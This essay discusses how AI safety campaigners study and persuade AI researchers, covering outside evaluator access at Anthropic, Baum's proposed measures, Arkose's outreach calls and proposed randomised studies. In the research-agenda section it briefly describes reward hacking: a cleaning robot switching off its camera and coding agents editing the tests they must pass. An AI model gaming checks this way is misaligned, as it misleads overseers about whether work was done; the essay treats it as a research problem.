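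AI companies and outside evaluators have argued over how much control the companies should have over what evaluators publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In October Anthropic announced terms with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six METR employees got company computers, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public.

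Other evaluators got much less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. This doesn't address Sacks's claim that METR has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, or the view of experts who told Reuters that companies shouldn't choose their own reviewers.

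Anthropic kept much of its September promise within about a month. But in December, thezvi argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs were giving evaluators less than the full access that the phrase "employee-like" had suggested. The exclusion of model architecture supports his argument, since many employees who build the models must know it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed laws that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei also described how he thinks good practices spread. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic.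 The other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it, and could adopt a good rule because of that mistake.

Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. This promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the one Anthropic dropped in February depended on its safeguards, which outsiders could at least try to assess. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain how the leaders would discover they were wrong. Amodei also hasn't said how much slower Anthropic should go, so even METR's staff would have no agreed speed to check it against.

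## Using the findings to plan research on beneficial AI

There is now evidence about AI researchers relevant to each measure Baum proposed in 2017, but it is much better for some measures than for others.

### How well the evidence supports Baum's measures

The case for respected messengers rests mainly on impressions. Gates, who interviewed AI researchers for *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), suspected that researchers listen only to interviewers from their own community. A junior person may qualify, since professors often let their graduate students guide their research. Fame doesn't seem to be enough. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, yet his essay came only fifth of the eight introductions that Gates and Burns ranked in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* The texts differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence too.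 A campaign that relies on one famous person is also weakened if he changes his mind, and his authority may persuade people to accept a bad argument.

There is even less evidence for framing. *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017) argued that people worried about AI should talk about "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk", to make discussions with sceptics more constructive, but it did not test this. Wording changes how researchers answer questionnaires, but nobody has shown that it changes what they work on. Dreksler and colleagues got a large effect by telling researchers that a project had no safeguards, but this gave them new information rather than reframing what they already knew. A frame can also succeed by hiding the disputed claim. For example, "accident" leaves out deliberate misuse, and may make people think of a car crash when the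 speaker means extinction.

Cultivating norms has better support, at least for norms that fit what researchers already do, such as publishing in free journals. Baum expected norms to last, but Google's promise about weapons lasted less than seven years. His assumption that well-meaning researchers usually succeed is also questionable. Someone who joins a frontier lab to make its models safer may also help it build more powerful ones sooner, and researchers disagree about whether joining does more good than harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also warns that people could use a culture of beneficial AI to preserve rigid or biased norms that hamper diversity and creativity.

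Stigma probably affects AI researchers, but safety advocates would regret the clearest example, which is the fear of seeming a crackpot for discussing an intelligence explosion. If stigma could keep researchers from studying a danger, it could also keep them from questioning a safety rule that doesn't work.

A stigma may also outlast the reason for it. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes surveys in which most American opponents of AI said they wouldn't change their views even if it proved safe and beneficial. These were members of the public, and researchers may pay more attention to evidence. But campaigners who attach a stigma to a technique should consider whether anyone could remove it if the technique later becomes safe.

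The best evidence concerns rules. The NeurIPS checklist soon got many more authors to disclose what they paid online workers, but they could easily look that up. Rules that ask for careful thought get one-line answers, and a rule that offends people can provoke a boycott, as the sanctions policy did. Organisers could avoid some of these failures by first testing a draft on authors and asking which parts they would answer without thinking.

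### Problems that researchers can start on

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, is a good model for a research agenda. It described how AI systems could cause unintended harm. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for cleaning, or switch off its camera because they rewarded it for seeing no mess. Machine-learning researchers could study such failures with the methods they already used, whatever they thought about superintelligence. Baum reports that Amodei considered the problems relevant to both near-term and long-term AI and said people from both camps had praised the paper. Amodei was describing the reception of his own paper, but his account fits what Gates heard from interviewees, who wanted a specific question close to their own work.

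The problem of making sure that AI shares human values has to be divided into smaller problems before anyone can start on it. For example, a doctoral student could measure how often a coding agent edits the tests it is supposed to pass, then find a way to train it to do this less often without completing fewer tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a later agenda, also divides the subject into smaller parts. Its section on risk assessment covers audits and benchmarks as well as the risk of losing control.

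Researchers may improve a score and forget why it mattered, as critics of benchmarking complain. For example, a student might stop a coding agent from editing tests but leave it just as likely to cheat in ways nobody measures. A research agenda should therefore explain how each problem relates to the larger worry, and what results would justify worrying less.

Evidence from current systems also seems more likely to change minds than another general argument, as Bengio's experience with ChatGPT suggests. Experimenters could answer sceptics who suspect a rigged test by agreeing on the test with a sceptic beforehand and publishing every run, including those in which nothing went wrong.

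A metasurvey on the proposal is also worth running before a campaign. Publishing the true level of support could help or hurt the campaign, depending on what researchers had assumed, so organisers should promise, before seeing the result, to publish it. If researchers already know the level of support, a campaigner needs new reasons or a less demanding request.

### What Arkose's conversations achieved

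Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that tried to interest experienced machine-learning professionals in AI safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-on-one calls with 311 of them, lasting 37 minutes on average. Staff described catastrophic risks from AI, connected safety research to the person's expertise, and discussed jobs, funding and training. They could also introduce people to one of 41 expert advisers.

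About half of the participants (52%) filled in a feedback form straight after the call, and 78% of these said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 41% of everyone who had a call. An earlier report from Arkose, covering 86 responses from its first 161 calls, shows how much acceleration people had in mind:

| Expected effect of the call | Share of the 86 responses |
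|---|---|
| Acceleration of up to 3 months | 61.6% |
| Acceleration of 3 to 12 months | 13.9% |
| Significant change of trajectory | 3.5% |

The last row represents three people. Arkose estimated its total costs at around $1,000 per call, so each of these three cases cost about $54,000 if nobody who skipped the form had a similar experience. That would be cheap if the call caused a senior scientist to change direction, but a waste if she was about to do so anyway.

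We can't tell which from the form, because it asked people to predict their own behaviour minutes after a friendly conversation. Arkose also sent a short form six months later and reports that people had taken a variety of concrete actions. But it had no comparison group and, for privacy reasons, did not publish individual successes. Its invitations had a 2.3% response rate, so participants were probably unusually open to the subject.

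Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of funding. Funders gave it little feedback, but it guessed that they may have worried that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety. The feedback forms can't rule out that effect, since people who disliked the call were presumably less likely to fill one in.

### Can the two camps work together?

In 2018 Baum argued that people concerned about present AI and people concerned about future AI should stop debating which matters more and work on what helps with both. He suggested three kinds of work: making it normal for researchers to care about society, technical research like that in *Concrete Problems*, and policy. For example, governments that regulate today's AI have to hire people who understand it, and those people will still be there when more powerful systems arrive.

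Baum thought campaigners should usually emphasise near-term problems, because most researchers and officials already care about them. Baum expected some of the people recruited this way to start thinking about future generations and worrying about the long term. Others would still care about society when technology that is now distant arrived. People who work on discrimination may reasonably object that this uses their cause to recruit for someone else's, though Baum says both sides would gain.

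A deeper objection is that the disagreement concerns values and power. Baum explains that people who count all future lives equally may see today's racial bias in sentencing as a minor issue, because it may have little effect on the distant future. A joint project on robustness won't make this view acceptable to someone who faces a longer sentence because of a biased program. Money is also limited, so someone has to decide how much goes to each problem. Baum is right that disagreement about which impacts to focus on is normal ethical and political debate, but the side with more money usually does better in political debates.

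Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Their findings support both sides of this argument. Some interviewees thought the two communities had the same goals and differed mainly in their methods. One of them found it hard to connect with the right experts. But another said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and a third thought a recent attempt to bring the communities together had been superficial. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant for both communities, so they probably missed many people who want nothing to do with the other community.

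Baum's plan therefore seems sound for problems that both communities want to solve, such as jailbreaking or unreliable benchmarks. It won't settle how to divide a budget between problems that only one community cares about. A funder who wants cooperation could let both communities help choose the problems, instead of inviting one to join a project the other has designed.

### Is it manipulative to study researchers in order to persuade them?

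A campaigner who learns which messenger or phrase works on a researcher could use it to bypass her judgment. Gates compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are, separately from how good the arguments are. But people who go to therapy have asked for help to change, whereas the researchers had agreed to an interview about their views on AI, and the invitation did not mention AI safety.

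A vague invitation, like the one AI Impacts sent in 2023, helps to avoid a biased sample. The vagueness seems acceptable for a survey, which only records opinions. An interviewer who plans to argue for a position should tell participants before starting and let them leave. They have already agreed to take part by then, so telling them biases the sample much less than saying so in the invitation would.

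Critics can also object that such research serves its funders. Donors who fear a catastrophe may pay to find out which arguments make researchers share that fear, and use the results to recruit researchers. If only one side can afford these studies, norms may move towards that side's views whether or not those views are correct.

One defence of using these findings to persuade researchers is that scientists try to persuade one another all the time, and that asking someone why she disagrees shows more respect than repeating the same argument. This defence holds only if researchers know who is funding the study and what it is for. Campaigners must also use only arguments they believe are sound, and only methods that would still work if the listener knew why they had chosen them. Choosing an interviewer for her charm probably fails this last condition, but telling researchers how many of their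 colleagues share a view meets it if the figure is accurate.

Campaigners must also be ready to change their own minds. Gates reports learning a lot from the interviews about gaps in their own understanding, which is a good sign. A research programme could go further by publishing the objections it couldn't answer and paying sceptics to design some of the studies. The critics would be right about donors who funded only the studies likely to produce converts.

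### Why technical researchers value studies of people less

Any programme of this kind needs technical researchers to take studies of people seriously. Bo and colleagues asked respondents how useful various methods would be for four risks from AI, including skill erosion, biased decisions and human extinction. They compared methods that involve people, such as trying out a remedy on users, with methods that don't, such as an automated benchmark.

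For a serious current problem, sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with its social setting, rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher on average. Technical researchers also preferred these methods, but by 0.32 points less, or about 0.4 points. Both groups saw less advantage in them for future risks, and by the same estimates the technical researchers' preference nearly disappears for a serious future risk such as extinction.

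Some of their reasons are good. Interviewees criticised existing experiments for poor controls and vague measures of things like trust, and companies can update a model before a study of its users is finished. Other reasons have more to do with habit and status. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another said that if she did human studies, people in her theoretical field would think she was only there because she was a woman.

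Respondents also rated what had kept them from doing such studies themselves, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact):

| Obstacle | Technical | Sociotechnical | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Getting ethics approval | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
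| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Lack of time was the highest-rated barrier overall, at 2.6. Both groups rated doubts about usefulness equally low, so not knowing how to do qualitative studies seems to hold technical researchers back more than thinking them worthless. Training and a co-author from the social sciences might help more than an essay on the value of qualitative research.

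Funding and supervisors can both limit what researchers study. One interviewee had to drop a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. A student whose adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores planned to include the work she cared about in her thesis but make it look like ordinary AI research.

Bo and colleagues have all done research with human participants, so they have a stake in concluding that the field needs more of it. But they give a good example of what can happen without it. Engineers developed ways for AI systems to explain their decisions, assuming that explanations help people work with AI. Experiments then showed that explanations can make people trust a system too much. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", which means adding a few participants to a badly designed study to make it look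 rigorous.

They were asking about studies of how AI affects people, but most of these obstacles would also apply to studies of AI researchers. Recruitment may be even harder, since researchers are busy and already ignore most of the surveys they get.

### Three studies worth running

In a repeated metasurvey, the organisers would ask the same researchers each year for their own views, their predictions of their colleagues' views, and what they had done at work. Asking for separate predictions about the people in their lab and the authors at their main conference would show whose opinions they misjudge. The organisers should ask for exact percentages and include a few facts they can check, such as the share of last year's papers that released code, so that someone who answers 50% to everything is easy to spot. A fresh sample each year would show whether the people who stay in the panel have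 come to differ from other researchers.

This would show whether people who change their minds first change their beliefs about their colleagues.

Arkose could have run a randomised trial by offering some volunteers a call immediately and the rest a call six months later, then comparing the two groups just before the second group's calls. Everyone would still have been offered a call. A better trial would add a third group who talk to an equally friendly sceptic. If both kinds of conversation moved people towards the interviewer's opinion by the same amount, charm or politeness would be a more likely explanation than the quality of the arguments.

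The follow-up should measure what people did as well as what they think, for example whether they applied for a grant or started a project. Assistants who don't know which group each person was in should do the coding. If 40% of participants drop out and answers six months apart correlate at 0.6, the trial would need about 230 people per group to detect a modest effect. That is far more than Field had, but three groups of that size would total only about twice as many people as Arkose called.

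Suppose a large conference wants authors to describe one specific way someone could misuse their work, and referees to comment on the answer. The organisers could stagger the change by randomly dividing the conference's subject areas into three groups and extending the rule to one more group each year. Authors might choose an area to avoid the rule, so the organisers should wait until authors have registered their abstracts to announce which areas it covers.

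If the share of papers with a specific discussion rose from 20% to 45% in the areas with the rule, and from 20% to 30% in the areas still waiting for it, the rule would account for about 15 of the 25 points and wider changes in the field for the other 10. This 15-point estimate would be too low if authors in the waiting areas copied what they saw elsewhere.

To find out whether the rule had become a norm, the organisers could check what the same authors wrote for conferences without the rule, and ask authors in each area what they think their colleagues expect. This study would be cheaper than the trial because the authors would be writing the papers anyway. However, it needs organisers who will admit they don't yet know whether their rule works.
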